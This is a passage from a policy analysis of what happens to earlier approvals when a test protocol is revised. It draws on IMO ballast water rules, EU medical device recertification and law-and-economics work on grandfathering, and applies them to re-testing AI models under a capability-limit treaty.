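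Grandfathering the equipment was also less risky than it would be for AI models, because inspectors can check whether a system works by sampling the water a ship discharges, rather than relying on an old laboratory test. An AI model has no single output to sample, and its harmful uses may be rare, hidden or still in the future, so regulators depend much more on the test. Sampling was still a weak safeguard while ports could detect discharges over the limit but were not supposed to penalise them.

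### How older systems perform in service

There appears to be no published comparison of failure rates between systems approved under the old guidelines and newer ones, which is surprising after more than nine years of an experience-building phase. The committee's rules for collecting data partly explain the gap. Member governments contribute voluntarily, send aggregated reports instead of raw data, and do not have to identify ships. This protects commercial information and encourages owners to cooperate, but it makes it difficult to trace a failed sample to a particular system and the test it had passed.

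The most direct recent evidence comes from Australia, which tested whether 30 ships discharging at its ports in 2025 met the limit. It also recorded how well their crews had been trained on the equipment. The training records are useful because a failed sample may result from poor maintenance or an untrained crew, as well as from a system that should not have passed its approval test.

Thirty ships are too few to settle whether systems approved under older tests fail more often. If six of the 30 had failed, the failure rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 37%. Comparing old and new approvals would split the sample into even smaller groups. If five of 15 ships with old approvals failed and two of 15 with new ones did, the old systems would seem more than twice as likely to fail, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about four times in ten. Researchers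 would need hundreds of ships, with the approval version recorded for each.

Industry evidence suggests that the problems also affect newer equipment. The tanker owners' association INTERTANKO keeps a database of ports with difficult water, such as sediment-heavy water, and in 2026 it reported continuing trouble with treatment systems worldwide. A survey by the shipping association BIMCO and others also found persistent operational problems. These bodies represent owners, who have an interest in blaming the water or the equipment. Still, if many failures come from conditions that no approval test covers well, re-testing the old systems under the Code would have found only some of the failures.

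An AI regulator could avoid this gap with little effort by recording the protocol version with every finding and every later incident. If models assessed under version 1 then had incidents more often than those assessed under version 2, the regulator would have a reason to re-test the version 1 models sooner.

### From approval tests to regular sampling

The committee has gradually added checks on individual ships. In 2020 it took up amendments requiring a commissioning test when a ship gets a new system. Riviera's *The delayed MEPC 75 has taken place* expected this to give operators some confidence that an installed system works as advertised. However, the test does not cover systems fitted years earlier, which are the most likely to have an old approval.

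The amendments that the committee approved in spring 2026 would cover them. According to DNV's *IMO MEPC 84* (2026), a summary by another company that certifies ships, inspectors would have to run biological tests at each ship's intermediate and renewal surveys to check that the discharge meets the limit. These surveys normally happen about twice in five years. Inspectors would also check that the system is properly installed and maintained and, where it uses chemicals, sample the residues every year.

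This would make it largely irrelevant which approval test a system had passed, because old and new systems alike would be judged on whether their water samples were clean. The closest equivalent for AI would be to test every model still in use at fixed intervals under the current protocol. The model that scored 31 could then stay on the market until its next scheduled test, but would need a new result to stay longer.

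The same package also changes the discharge limit to include the maximum concentrations of treatment chemicals that already applied under the approval process, so exceeding them could breach the limit itself. An owner might therefore fail a survey in 2028 because the sampling is new or because the limit covers more, but only the broader limit changes what the law forbids.

The committee planned to adopt the amendments at its next session, from 30 November to 4 December 2026, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*. DNV expected the amendments to take effect in spring 2028 and the protection from penalties to end at the same time. The protection would then have lasted about ten and a half years. It could end later because, according to the committee's report, its end also depends on amendments to the BWMS Code, which the committee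 had not finished in spring 2026.

The unfinished amendments would make the approval test harder again, with more demanding test water and an endurance test. Global TestNet, which represents testing laboratories, objected that laboratories could not reliably reproduce the proposed concentrations of organisms. The equipment manufacturers' association was concerned about how broad some of the changes were. Once the amendments are settled, the committee will have to decide what happens to systems approved under the present Code. The Convention requires systems installed since October 2020 to have approval under the Code "as may be amended", so without a clear transition rule, owners and inspectors could again disagree about which version applies.

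## Recertification of medical devices in the European Union

Makers of medical devices in the EU had to replace nearly all their old certificates, whereas shipowners could keep ballast water systems that had passed only the old test. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), adopted in 2017, originally gave manufacturers until May 2024. Certifiers could not finish the work in time, so the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device.

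The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers products from sticking plasters to pacemakers, in four risk classes from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). Manufacturers of all but the simplest devices need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company that a national authority has approved as a certifier. One kind of certificate covers the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning how it designs, makes and monitors its devices. The riskiest devices also need a product certificate.

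### New requirements as well as new assessments

The MDR changed both what manufacturers must prove and how certifiers check it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the law, notes that the MDR required more clinical evidence and a more robust assessment. A hip implant could therefore fail because its maker had never collected the required evidence, even if the certifier's methods had stayed the same. The equivalent under the AI treaty would be for members to lower the limit and revise the protocol at the same time.

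This limits what the case can show about a change of test method. If a company drops a device because a new clinical study would cost more than the device earns, the new requirements caused the withdrawal. The lessons about scheduling still apply, because assessors face much the same problem whenever they must reassess nearly every product at once, and companies respond to deadlines in similar ways whatever the reason for the new assessment.

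The MDR also cancelled the certifiers' own approvals under the old law, so they had to qualify again before they could issue new certificates. The European Commission says very few had done so when the MDR took effect, which created bottlenecks. A treaty body would risk the same bottlenecks if it revised its protocol and re-accredited its evaluators at the same time.

### Four sets of dates

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) let old certificates remain valid until their printed expiry dates, but not beyond May 2024. The EU then changed the timetable three times. The European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations*, a list of amendments and corrections, includes the first two changes.

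| Change | Start of the new law | End of the transition for older devices |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, 2017 | 26 May 2020 | 27 May 2024 at the latest |
| Correction, December 2019 | 26 May 2020 | Adds a transition until 26 May 2024 for class I devices that need a notified body for the first time |
| Regulation (EU) 2020/561, April 2020 | 26 May 2021 | Still May 2024 |
| Regulation (EU) 2023/607, March 2023 | 26 May 2021 | 31 December 2027 for class III and most class IIb implants, 31 December 2028 for other devices |

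In response to the COVID-19 pandemic, the 2020 amendment postponed the new law's start by a year. It did not move the end of the transition period, which shrank from four years to three. Notified bodies could still issue certificates under the old law until the new one applied, so a manufacturer could renew an old certificate in early 2021, sell the device for three more years, and put off the harder assessment.

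The 2023 amendment kept old certificates in force after their printed expiry date, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)10* shows. It also abolished the date by which sellers had to clear old stock from the supply chain. Some certificates that had already expired became valid again, mainly where the manufacturer had signed a contract for the new assessment before they expired. Custom-made class III implants got a shorter transition, until 26 May 2026. The EU has twice extended the separate transition for diagnostic tests, which now ends between 2027 and 2029.

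### What manufacturers had to do for the extra time

The 2023 extension was conditional. Under the Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the adopted text of the amendment, a manufacturer can use the later dates only if it meets these conditions:

- **Application.** By 26 May 2024 it had set up a quality management system that meets the MDR and had formally applied to a notified body.
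- **Contract.** By 26 September 2024 it had signed a written agreement with the notified body for the assessment.
- **No significant change.** The device still complies with the old law, and its design and intended purpose have not changed significantly.
- **Safety.** The device does not pose an unacceptable risk to health or safety.

A device can still be sold under its old certificate, but a notified body must keep checking the manufacturer, and the MDR's rules on monitoring devices in use and reporting serious incidents also apply.

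A company that had not applied by May 2024 lost the extension then, long before 2027. An AI treaty could copy this by letting a version 1 finding stand only if the developer gives evaluators access to the model by a fixed date. The ban on significant changes would also suit AI, but it can delay improvements, since a manufacturer that substantially redesigns an old device needs a new certificate before selling the redesigned version. A treaty should say clearly that a developer may add safeguards without losing its version 1 finding.

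A weakness of the conditions is that the manufacturer has no deadline between September 2024 and the end of the transition. It could apply with a poor file, sign the contract, and then answer the notified body's questions slowly for three years. A deadline for submitting a complete file would have been more useful than the one for signing the contract.

### Applications, certificates and waiting times

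The Commission has paid for regular surveys of the notified bodies. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives running totals up to 28 February 2026.

| Date | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021, when the MDR began to apply | 2,721 | 340 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| March 2023, when the EU extended the transition | 10,818 | 2,951 |
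| February 2024 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| June 2024, just after the application deadline | 25,987 | 8,900 |
| February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

By February 2026, 52 notified bodies could certify devices under the MDR. Including those for diagnostic tests, the total had grown from 39 in spring 2023 to 53. Despite this growth, figures in Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) imply that the association's members, which issue about four-fifths of the certificates, issued fewer MDR certificates in 2025 (about 4,300) than in 2024 (about 4,800).

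Most notified bodies (62%) report that a new quality management certificate takes 13 to 18 months from contract. When the device also needs a product certificate, 51% report 13 to 18 months and another 41% report longer. Each notified body counts equally in these percentages, however many certificates it issues. Agreeing the contract beforehand takes more than two months in about a third of cases.

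Both the 32,898 applications and the 18,010 certificates include work on changes to devices that already had an MDR certificate, so the difference between the two totals is not a backlog. Without the 9,724 applications for changes and the 989 refusals, about 22,200 applications remain. Notified bodies had issued about 9,700 first-time certificates, which leaves roughly 12,500 applications without one. That figure is approximate because it includes some applications for new devices and applications that manufacturers withdrew or moved to another notified body, and because one application can lead to several certificates.

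The surveys also do not show whether the 2028 deadline is realistic. In the first two months of 2026, notified bodies issued about 200 first-time certificates a month. At that pace they would issue about 6,900 more by the end of 2028, little more than half the number needed. Between February and October 2025 the recorded pace was about 400 a month, which would be enough, but some notified bodies later revised how they count certificates.

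A shortage of assessors is only part of the explanation. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of the results published in August 2025, reports that manufacturers account for 58% of the time an assessment takes and notified bodies for 42%. In the 2026 survey, 38 of the 52 notified bodies said that no more than half of the files they received were complete. Incomplete applications were the reason for 131 refusals, and a lack of resources at the notified body was the reason for 30. However, the survey does not cover contacts before an application, when an overloaded notified body might tell a company to go elsewhere.

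An AI regulator may receive fewer incomplete files, since it can run a standard test itself once it has the model. The MDR figures are still a reason to measure how long assessments take, including both the developers' and the evaluators' time, before setting a deadline.

### Devices withdrawn from the market

The 2023 extension was based largely on a prediction that many devices would miss the deadline, creating a risk of shortages. Its recitals, in EU Monitor's copy, call this delay "very likely" because many manufacturers, especially smaller ones, were not ready. They also cite reports from healthcare professionals that the risk of shortages was "imminent".

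The prediction that notified bodies would not finish by the original deadline was probably right. By June 2024, just after that deadline, they had issued 8,900 certificates for almost 26,000 applications. The extension had removed the pressure to finish by then, so the total might have been higher without it, but it is very unlikely to have been three times as high. The prediction that patients would face shortages remains untested because the EU changed the law first.

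There appears to be no published count of the devices that manufacturers have withdrawn because of the MDR. The closest figure comes from a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that the study found more than half of medical device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the rules for devices and diagnostic tests. This is evidence of real withdrawals, but it counts companies rather than devices, so a firm that dropped one outdated catheter counts the same as one that dropped a hundred products. It also does not show whether hospitals could buy substitutes.

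The European Commission's evaluation also found that certain devices had become less available, particularly innovative and niche ones. This is more worrying than the general figure because a niche device may have no replacement. But the finding does not separate the effect of waiting for a certificate from the effect of the cost of new clinical evidence. If only the test method changed, only the wait would be likely to recur.

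EurLexa's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1860* (2024) may produce better data. Since January 2025, a manufacturer that expects to interrupt or stop supplying a device must normally give six months' notice if this could seriously harm patients or public health. Authorities should therefore learn of the most serious cases, but not of every product that leaves the market. An AI treaty could avoid this gap by requiring developers to record why they withdraw a model during a transition, including whether they were still waiting for a re-test.

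### A necessary repair or a reward for waiting

The extension looks necessary from a hospital's point of view, because a missed deadline would have harmed its patients, including those who needed devices with good safety records. Even a well-prepared manufacturer could not get a certificate unless a notified body had time to assess its device. Citeline's *European Parliament Calls For Risk-Related Extensions Under MDR And IVDR* reports that the Parliament's health committee called a deferral "inevitable" in late 2022 and asked the Commission to link any delay to the device's risk class. The 2023 amendment did so by giving class III devices and most class IIb implants a year less than other devices.

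A manufacturer that had paid for the new assessment early, however, faced competitors that could keep selling on old certificates for up to four and a half more years. These included companies that had not yet applied in March 2023, which had another 14 months to apply. After the EU had changed the timetable three times, companies also had some reason to expect a fourth change.

The application figures support part of this complaint. About two-thirds of the applications recorded by February 2026 arrived after March 2023, though many of these were for changes to newly certified devices. The total rose by 5,563 in the four months around the May 2024 deadline, the largest increase between any two surveys, and by only 2,050 in the next four months. Manufacturers evidently responded to a deadline that carried consequences, which suggests that some could have applied sooner. But the figures cannot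 show how many manufacturers had been waiting for a notified body to take them on.

By 2023 the EU had little choice but to grant an extension, though it may also have rewarded companies that helped to make it necessary. The mistake was waiting until then to set a deadline for applications. If the 2017 law had required them by, say, May 2022, manufacturers would have had to act earlier, and the Commission would have seen the shortage of assessors two years before certificates were due to lapse. NIST's seven-year transition for cryptographic modules also lacked an early application deadline and ended with a similar queue.

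A general extension would be harder to justify for an AI capability limit than for medical devices. A patient may go without treatment when a hospital loses an old device, but users of a withdrawn AI model can often switch to another one. A regulator short of evaluators could still give more time to models far below the limit.

### The proposal to end five-year certificates

Under the current Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a new certificate lasts at most five years. In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing this limit. Notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews "proportionate to the risk of the device" while the certificate remained valid. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* adds that a certificate could still have an end date if there was a reason for one. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and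 in vitro diagnostic* (2025), unlimited validity was an industry demand, and the proposal leaves open how often the reviews would happen.

MDR certificates last at most five years, so manufacturers that moved early are coming up for renewal while others are still waiting for their first certificate. Notified bodies had issued about 5,600 certificates by October 2023, and most of those still in force will expire by October 2028, before the transition ends for lower-risk devices. Each renewal takes assessors away from devices that don't yet have an MDR certificate, and a manufacturer that moved early may pay for two assessments before a slower competitor has finished one.

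*Re-certification under MDR/IVDR FAQs* (2025), by COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health IT equipment, says that recertifying a device can be as extensive as the first assessment. It argues that notified bodies have already reviewed any substantial changes, so they should only verify those changes instead of reviewing the whole file again. That would save work as long as the assessment method stays the same. Once the method has improved, reviewers would have to apply it to the unchanged parts too in order to catch faults that the first assessment missed.

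The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, some of which earn money from independent checks, warned on 3 December 2026 that the reform would reduce such checks and could create new risks for patients. Parliament's health committee voted on the reform the same day. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes the committee's version as largely keeping the Commission's proposal.

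According to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), the full Parliament is expected to vote on the reform in December. Parliament and the EU's member states must then agree on a common text before the reform can become law. Until it does, the five-year limit applies, and manufacturers whose first MDR certificates are about to expire still have to renew them.

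## Setting transition rules for AI models

The EU extended its medical device deadline because certifiers had run out of time. The extension did not settle what the EU owed the makers of older devices. Legal scholars and economists have argued about such obligations since the 1970s, mostly in relation to taxes, land and power plants. Their arguments also apply to a treaty on AI capabilities, though some are much weaker there.

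### Why an earlier finding might deserve protection

A developer whose model passed version 1 of the treaty's protocol can appeal to reliance, to notice or to cost.

The weak part of the argument from reliance is its claim about expectations. According to the argument, the developer made commitments because of the finding, such as long hosting contracts, and reasonably expected the finding to last, so whoever upsets that expectation should soften the loss. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, calls such arguments circular. Whether developers can reasonably expect protection depends on whether regulators usually protect old results, so the expectation cannot settle whether regulators should protect them.

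The treaty's drafters can shape what developers expect by how they define a finding's period of validity. If a finding is valid "until the next revision", a developer that signs a three-year contract knowingly risks the finding lapsing before the contract ends. A printed expiry date is a promise, so the regulator needs a stronger reason to cut the period short.

A more practical version of the argument is that companies will invest less if the rules may tighten later. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, agrees that they will but doesn't think this is a reason to avoid tightening the rules. A company that meets a standard does not pay for the harm it still causes, so companies already do more of a risky activity than they would if they bore its full cost. Discouraging some of that activity does no damage, provided the new standard is justified.

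The argument from notice rests only on the premise that people should have time to comply with a new rule. That premise is hard to dispute, but it supports a delay, not a permanent exemption. The right length of delay depends on the task. A developer can give evaluators access to a model within days, while a hospital may need months to move its software to a different model.

Cost is the best of the three arguments, and Shavell illustrates it with numbers. A company owns a safety device that keeps the chance of an accident at 7%. A better device costs $20,000 and would lower the chance to 5%. If an accident would do $700,000 of damage, switching reduces expected harm by $14,000, which is less than the new device costs, so the company should keep the old one. A new company without a device should buy the better one. The law can therefore sensibly hold the two companies to different standards.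 But if an accident would do $900,000 of damage and a $22,000 device would lower the chance to 4%, switching would reduce expected harm by $27,000, and the older company should switch too.

With Shavell's refinements, the older company should keep what it has when

new device + cost of switching − resale value of the old device − upkeep of the old device > reduction in expected harm

An extra $8,000 to install the $22,000 device would reverse the second result, because the company would spend $30,000 to prevent $27,000 of harm.

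Shavell's argument covers only durable precautions, which keep reducing risk after a company has paid for them. A smoke scrubber, for example, keeps cleaning smoke after the law changes. A developer's filters and identity checks also reduce risk, so Shavell's reasoning could let the developer keep them when a newer design is only slightly better. It gives almost no protection to a test score, which doesn't itself reduce risk. Shavell also assumes that everyone knows the size of the harm by the time lawmakers must decide, but a regulator needs the re-test to find that out for an AI model.

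### Why it might not

The main argument against protecting earlier findings is that it lets the harm continue if version 2 shows that some approved models exceed the limit. This argument is very strong if version 2 is simply a better measurement. A developer can counter that version 2 measures something different, as METR partly conceded about its own revision.

The US Clean Air Act shows how protecting existing facilities from new rules can go wrong. Power plants built before 1970 were exempt from the standards that applied to later ones. When Shavell wrote, many of them were still running, mostly on coal, and they produced most of the air pollution from power generation. Shavell thinks some protection was justified but should have had a time limit or required evidence that it was still deserved, because old plants cost more to maintain each year, pollution controls improve, and the known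 harm from emissions had grown.

Zoning law has a similar exemption that causes far less trouble. A house built 30 feet from the road can usually stay there after the required distance rises to 50 feet. Moving it will be just as expensive in thirty years, and the neighbours would gain little. Exempting an old AI finding is more like exempting the power plant, because the possible gap between the recorded score and what a user can get from the model grows as elicitation improves.

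Protection also rewards companies for keeping old products. *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2006) deals with rules that depend on a plant's age. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005), a survey, reports that such rules delay the replacement of durable goods and so raise the total cost of reducing pollution. In some cases they also slowed environmental progress.

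Under a capability limit, a model that passed version 1 of the test but would fail version 2 is more capable than any new model the treaty allows. Customers would want to keep it, and its developer could not lawfully release anything as good. It might therefore stay in use for longer, even though AI developers replace their models every few months for commercial reasons. An old power plant has no such advantage over new ones, since its electricity is the same as theirs.

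Companies may also rush to qualify for protected status under version 1. Shavell notes that a firm might enter a harmful activity early just to get such status. The treaty could remove most of this advantage by providing that any version 1 finding issued after version 2 is published lapses on the day version 2 takes effect.

### Whether developers can plan for a revision

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) argues that uncertainty about future law is in many respects like any other business uncertainty. Governments normally leave companies to handle a fall in demand, and the same approach seems more efficient when the law changes. A company that expects relief from a legal change has less reason to prepare for it. Kaplow's 2003 paper is more cautious and offers a way to analyse the problem, but doesn't recommend one rule for every case. It also notes that relief weakens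 the reform it accompanies, which is harmful if the reform is good and helpful if it is bad.

Shavell replies that this reasoning works only under strict liability, where a company pays for all the harm it causes. Such a company will replace its scrubber exactly when the replacement is worth the money, so the law does not need to exempt anyone. Under a fixed standard, the regulator makes that decision and should sometimes let the company keep its old scrubber. The company also cannot prepare for a future standard, because the current one determines which scrubber it must install.

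That last point does not apply to AI models. A capability limit sets the highest permitted score, but the developer chooses how far below it to stay. A developer that expects no protection from re-testing has a reason to leave a margin in case better elicitation raises the score, while one that expects its original finding to stand can release a model one point under the limit. On this question, Kaplow's argument fits AI models better than Shavell's.

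Kaplow's reliance on the market is less convincing. In 2008 Shavell also thought that private insurance made government relief unnecessary, but his *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (2024) argues that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable. A new law causes losses to many companies at once, which makes the risk hard to insure. Shavell concludes that new standards should generally be somewhat milder than they would otherwise be. A protocol revision would also affect many developers at once. The largest could absorb the loss of one model, so the case for mildness applies mainly to small companies that depend on a single product.

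### Re-testing, withdrawal and punishment

These arguments are easier to weigh once the treaty separates three things it might demand of a developer.

| Demand | What it costs the developer | When it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a re-test | Some staff time, and the risk of a bad result | As soon as version 2 is public |
| Restrict or withdraw the model | Customers and revenue | After a result above the limit, with time for users to move |
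| Pay a penalty for the past | Money and reputation | Only if the developer hid what it knew |

A developer has almost no grounds for refusing a re-test. It loses little by allowing one, and a model that is below the limit should pass. Reliance and cost matter much more when deciding whether to withdraw a model, because other companies may have built products on it. Even then, they justify only a delay or added safeguards, because they don't make the model less dangerous.

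The notice argument is strongest against a penalty, since nobody can change past conduct to comply with a new rule. Kaplow nevertheless thinks that applying new rules to past conduct may sometimes be best. A company that might one day have to pay for dumping a currently unregulated chemical has a reason to be careful with it now. Similarly, a developer that feared a penalty for an undiscovered ability in its model would search for such abilities itself. But it would also have a reason to keep quiet about what it found, a problem that penalising only concealment would avoid.

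Compensation for actual damage is a separate matter. If someone uses the model to shut down a power grid, a court could order the developer to pay damages regardless of which protocol the model passed. On Shavell's analysis, shielding the developer from that liability because of an old finding would only weaken its incentive to take care.

### The WTO's six months

Article 2.12 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires a "reasonable interval" between publishing a product rule and applying it, so that foreign producers can adapt their products or production methods. In the WTO's *Implementation-related Issues and Concerns* (2001), trade ministers defined this interval as normally at least six months, unless waiting that long would defeat the rule's legitimate purpose.

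The number mattered when Indonesia challenged a US ban on flavoured cigarettes that had taken effect after three months. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body held that Indonesia only had to show that the interval was shorter than six months. It was then for the United States to justify the shorter one, by proving any of the following:

- An urgent problem of safety, health, environmental protection or national security surrounded the rule's adoption.
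- Indonesian producers could have adapted within three months.
- A six-month wait would have made the rule ineffective.

The United States did not claim that the problem was urgent. It argued that more time would have made no difference, because Indonesian producers had still not changed their cigarettes 16 months later. The Appellate Body took this as evidence that the producers needed more than three months.

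For a test protocol, six months is a benchmark, not a binding rule. The agreement covers products, and lawyers could dispute whether a model that customers use over the internet counts as a product. Test procedures fall under Article 5.9, not Article 2.12. Both articles require a reasonable interval in nearly the same words, but the ministers' decision mentions only Article 2.12.

The reason for the six-month interval is a better guide than its length. Producers get six months because they may have to redesign something, but a developer does not have to redesign anything for a re-test. The treaty could therefore let evaluators start re-testing on the day version 2 is published, but prevent the results from forcing a model off the market for six months. This delay would give users of a failing model some warning.

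Consultation takes more time. The WTO's *TBT Committee Decisions and Recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017) sets a normal period of 60 days for comments on a draft and encourages countries to allow 90. It also encourages them to allow more than six months before a rule takes effect. Even at the minimum, a protocol would be about eight months old when it took effect. METR's last two updates were less than ten months apart, so a treaty body that followed the WTO's timetable for every revision would always be enforcing a fairly old test.

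### One re-test for every copy

Copies of an AI model with the same weights have the same abilities when run in the same way, so the result of one re-test can apply across many products and sites, and to millions of users. Evaluators can confirm that two copies match by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files, so each finding should record the model's hash. A fine-tuned copy will have a different hash and needs its own assessment.

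The cost per model is modest. At the $10 or so that AISI paid per hacking run, METR's usual thousand runs would cost about $10,000 in computing, though a harder test on a more expensive model could cost many times that. Staff time probably costs more. If it brings the total to $50,000, and leaving an over-limit model in use would cause $5 million of expected harm, a re-test is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bad result exceeds 1%:

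$50,000 / $5,000,000 = 0.01

The harm figure is invented, and it would be far too low for help with biological weapons. At these prices, the shortage of evaluators is a better reason than cost to leave a model untested.

### Retired models and open weights

Evaluators can re-test a retired model only if somebody has kept its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Storage is cheap, since a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But a company can keep its weights without letting inspectors run them, so a treaty would also have to require access. The developer should also keep the software that runs the model, since METR found that some old models would have needed large changes to work with its current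 setup.

Most retired models do not need a re-test. If nobody can use a model, its finding can lapse, and the developer can apply for a new finding before bringing the model back. This shortens the queue at almost no risk. The exceptions are models that thieves may have copied and models whose old results still support something else, such as a newer model's exemption from testing.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so evaluators can re-test it without the developer's permission for as long as a copy exists. But no regulator can recall the model. The developer and hosting companies can stop offering it, but private copies will still work. A re-test is still useful because defenders can learn from it what attackers may now be able to do.

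Before a model's weights are released, the treaty has to allow for future revisions to the test. In a footnote, Shavell cites research on irreversible decisions, such as cutting down a forest before anyone knows what it is worth. In such cases it is often better to wait until the uncertainty is resolved. Releasing weights is equally irreversible, so an open model should need a wider margin below the limit than one its developer hosts. If the limit is 60 and a revision might add as many as 18 points, an open model should score no more than 42 to stay within the limit after one revision, and no more than 24 to stay within it after two. Developers would object, with reason, that this keeps useful models from researchers who need them. The treaty's members would have to decide how many revisions the margin should cover.

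### 24 models and three laboratories

Suppose that a treaty sets its limit at 60 on a 100-point scale. When the treaty body publishes version 2, 24 models are in use with version 1 findings below the limit. A re-test takes one laboratory 10 working days, and there are three laboratories. The shortest possible time for all the re-tests is

models × days per model / laboratories = 24 × 10 / 3 = 80 working days

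Re-testing every model would take the laboratories 16 weeks. Version 2 would take effect after six months, or about 26 weeks, so they could finish before then, and no old finding would need a grace period after that date.

The formula assumes that the laboratories do nothing else and never repeat a test. If one test in five needs repeating, the work takes at least 96 days. If the laboratories spend half their time on new models, the original 80 days become 160, and only 18 of the 24 models will have results after six months. The treaty body should do this calculation before it announces a date, or it may have to grant extensions, as the EU did for medical devices. Kaplow warns that people eventually ignore a government's promises and plan around what it usually does.

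Since some models must wait to be re-tested, the order matters. The regulator can begin by testing a few models under both protocols. It should choose them itself, from several developers and across the range of scores. Testing six models would take the three laboratories 20 days. Suppose their scores rise by 7, 9, 11, 13, 14 and 18 points. The average rise is 12 points, and each model's rise is within 6 points of that average.

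The regulator then adds 12, give or take 6, to the other models' old scores.

| Score under version 1 | Likely score under version 2 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36 to 48 | The finding stands provisionally |
| 45 | 51 to 63 | The laboratories re-test the model |
| 56 | 62 to 74 | The laboratories re-test it first, under interim restrictions |

For the model at 30, even the largest expected rise leaves 12 points to spare. The same reasoning applies to any score up to 42. "Provisionally" means that the finding still counts but lapses on a fixed date, or earlier if new evidence undermines it. Because METR's shifts were uneven, the regulator should use the estimate only to order the queue, not record it as a score.

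A model that scored from 43 to 54 could fall on either side of the limit when re-tested. Its developer can continue as before until the new results are available, because the evidence does not yet support a restriction.

At 55 or above, even the smallest expected rise puts the model over the limit. Interim restrictions should be easy to reverse, since the estimate may be wrong. The regulator might bar new customers, cap the token budget at its current level, require filters for dangerous requests and forbid release of the weights. Version 2 is not yet in force, so the treaty itself has to grant the power to impose these restrictions.

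Suppose that of the 18 models outside the trial, three score 55 or above, six score 43 to 54, and nine score 42 or below. The three highest-scoring models are the most urgent and have results by day 30. The next six have results by day 50, and the last nine would take until day 80. The regulator can finish re-testing the first nine 10 days sooner by including the three highest-scoring models in the trial, because they need a re-test anyway.

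If the model that scored 56 then scores 66 on day 30, its developer and customers still have about 100 working days before version 2 takes effect. In that time, the developer can add safeguards that bring the model into compliance, if the treaty allows that, or move customers elsewhere.

### When the shift differs between models

An average can be badly misleading. Suppose version 2 mainly adds a larger token budget, and the regulator tries it on only three models. One was trained to reason at length and gains 32 points. The other two hardly use the extra tokens and gain 2 points each. The average gain is again 12 points, which is far from what any of the models gained.

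If the regulator relies on that average, it makes both kinds of mistake. A reasoning model that scored 30 keeps its finding even though it would score 62 if re-tested, while restrictions fall on a simpler model that scored 56 and would now score 58. The regulator would have noticed the problem by looking at each of the three gains.

The six-model trial also gives less certainty than it seems to. If gains follow a bell curve, the trial establishes the average gain fairly well, but a seventh model still has about a one in five chance of gaining less than 6 or more than 18. A band that should contain the next model's gain 95% of the time runs from about 1 to 23. With this wider band, the model that scored 30 would now score between 31 and 53 and keep its finding, but models that scored from 38 to 42 would also need a re-test.

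Knowing why scores rise also helps evaluators decide which models to re-test. If the main change is the token budget, they can check the old logs for models that often ran out of tokens. They should re-test those models whatever their scores. A separate trial for each type of model is even better, if there are enough models to make it meaningful.

The regulator could also re-test some of the provisional findings at random. This would reveal a widespread error but would probably miss a rare one. If one of the nine low-scoring models is over the limit, testing three of them gives a one in three chance of finding it. Testing all nine takes only 30 working days, so a regulator with 24 models should re-test them all and use the sorting only to decide the order. With 500 models and the same three laboratories, re-testing them all would take more than six years. Some findings would have to stand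 without a re-test, and the wider band would be worth the extra testing.

### An emergency clause

The ordinary timetable is too slow for some discoveries. Suppose that on day 25 someone publishes a scaffold that lets the model that scored 30 reach about 70. Under the sorting rule, that model is among the last in the queue, and its finding stands until it is re-tested. An emergency clause would let the regulator suspend the finding at once and send the model to the next free laboratory. The test would take 10 working days to produce a result and would delay every other model waiting for that laboratory by the same amount.

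The WTO agreement lets a country skip the usual notice and consultation on a test procedure when urgent problems of safety, health, environmental protection or national security arise. The country must then immediately notify the other members, explain the problem, and consider their comments. An AI treaty could include the same clause, with the technical details kept confidential if publishing them would help attackers.

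The emergency suspension clause needs a trigger that is hard for developers to dispute or for the regulator to interpret too broadly. The trigger could be a serious incident, or a partial test by a treaty laboratory in which the model scores at least 5 points over the limit. The suspension should end automatically after, say, 30 working days unless a full re-test has confirmed the result, which gives the regulator a reason to finish quickly. The regulator should also have to follow published criteria. Kaplow warns that deciding on relief case by case encourages lobbying, and an emergency power without criteria would also encourage competitors to lobby for suspensions.

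For an open-weight model, suspension would affect only companies that host or sell it. The regulator would instead have to use the time to warn the operators of likely targets and give them the test results they need to strengthen their defences.
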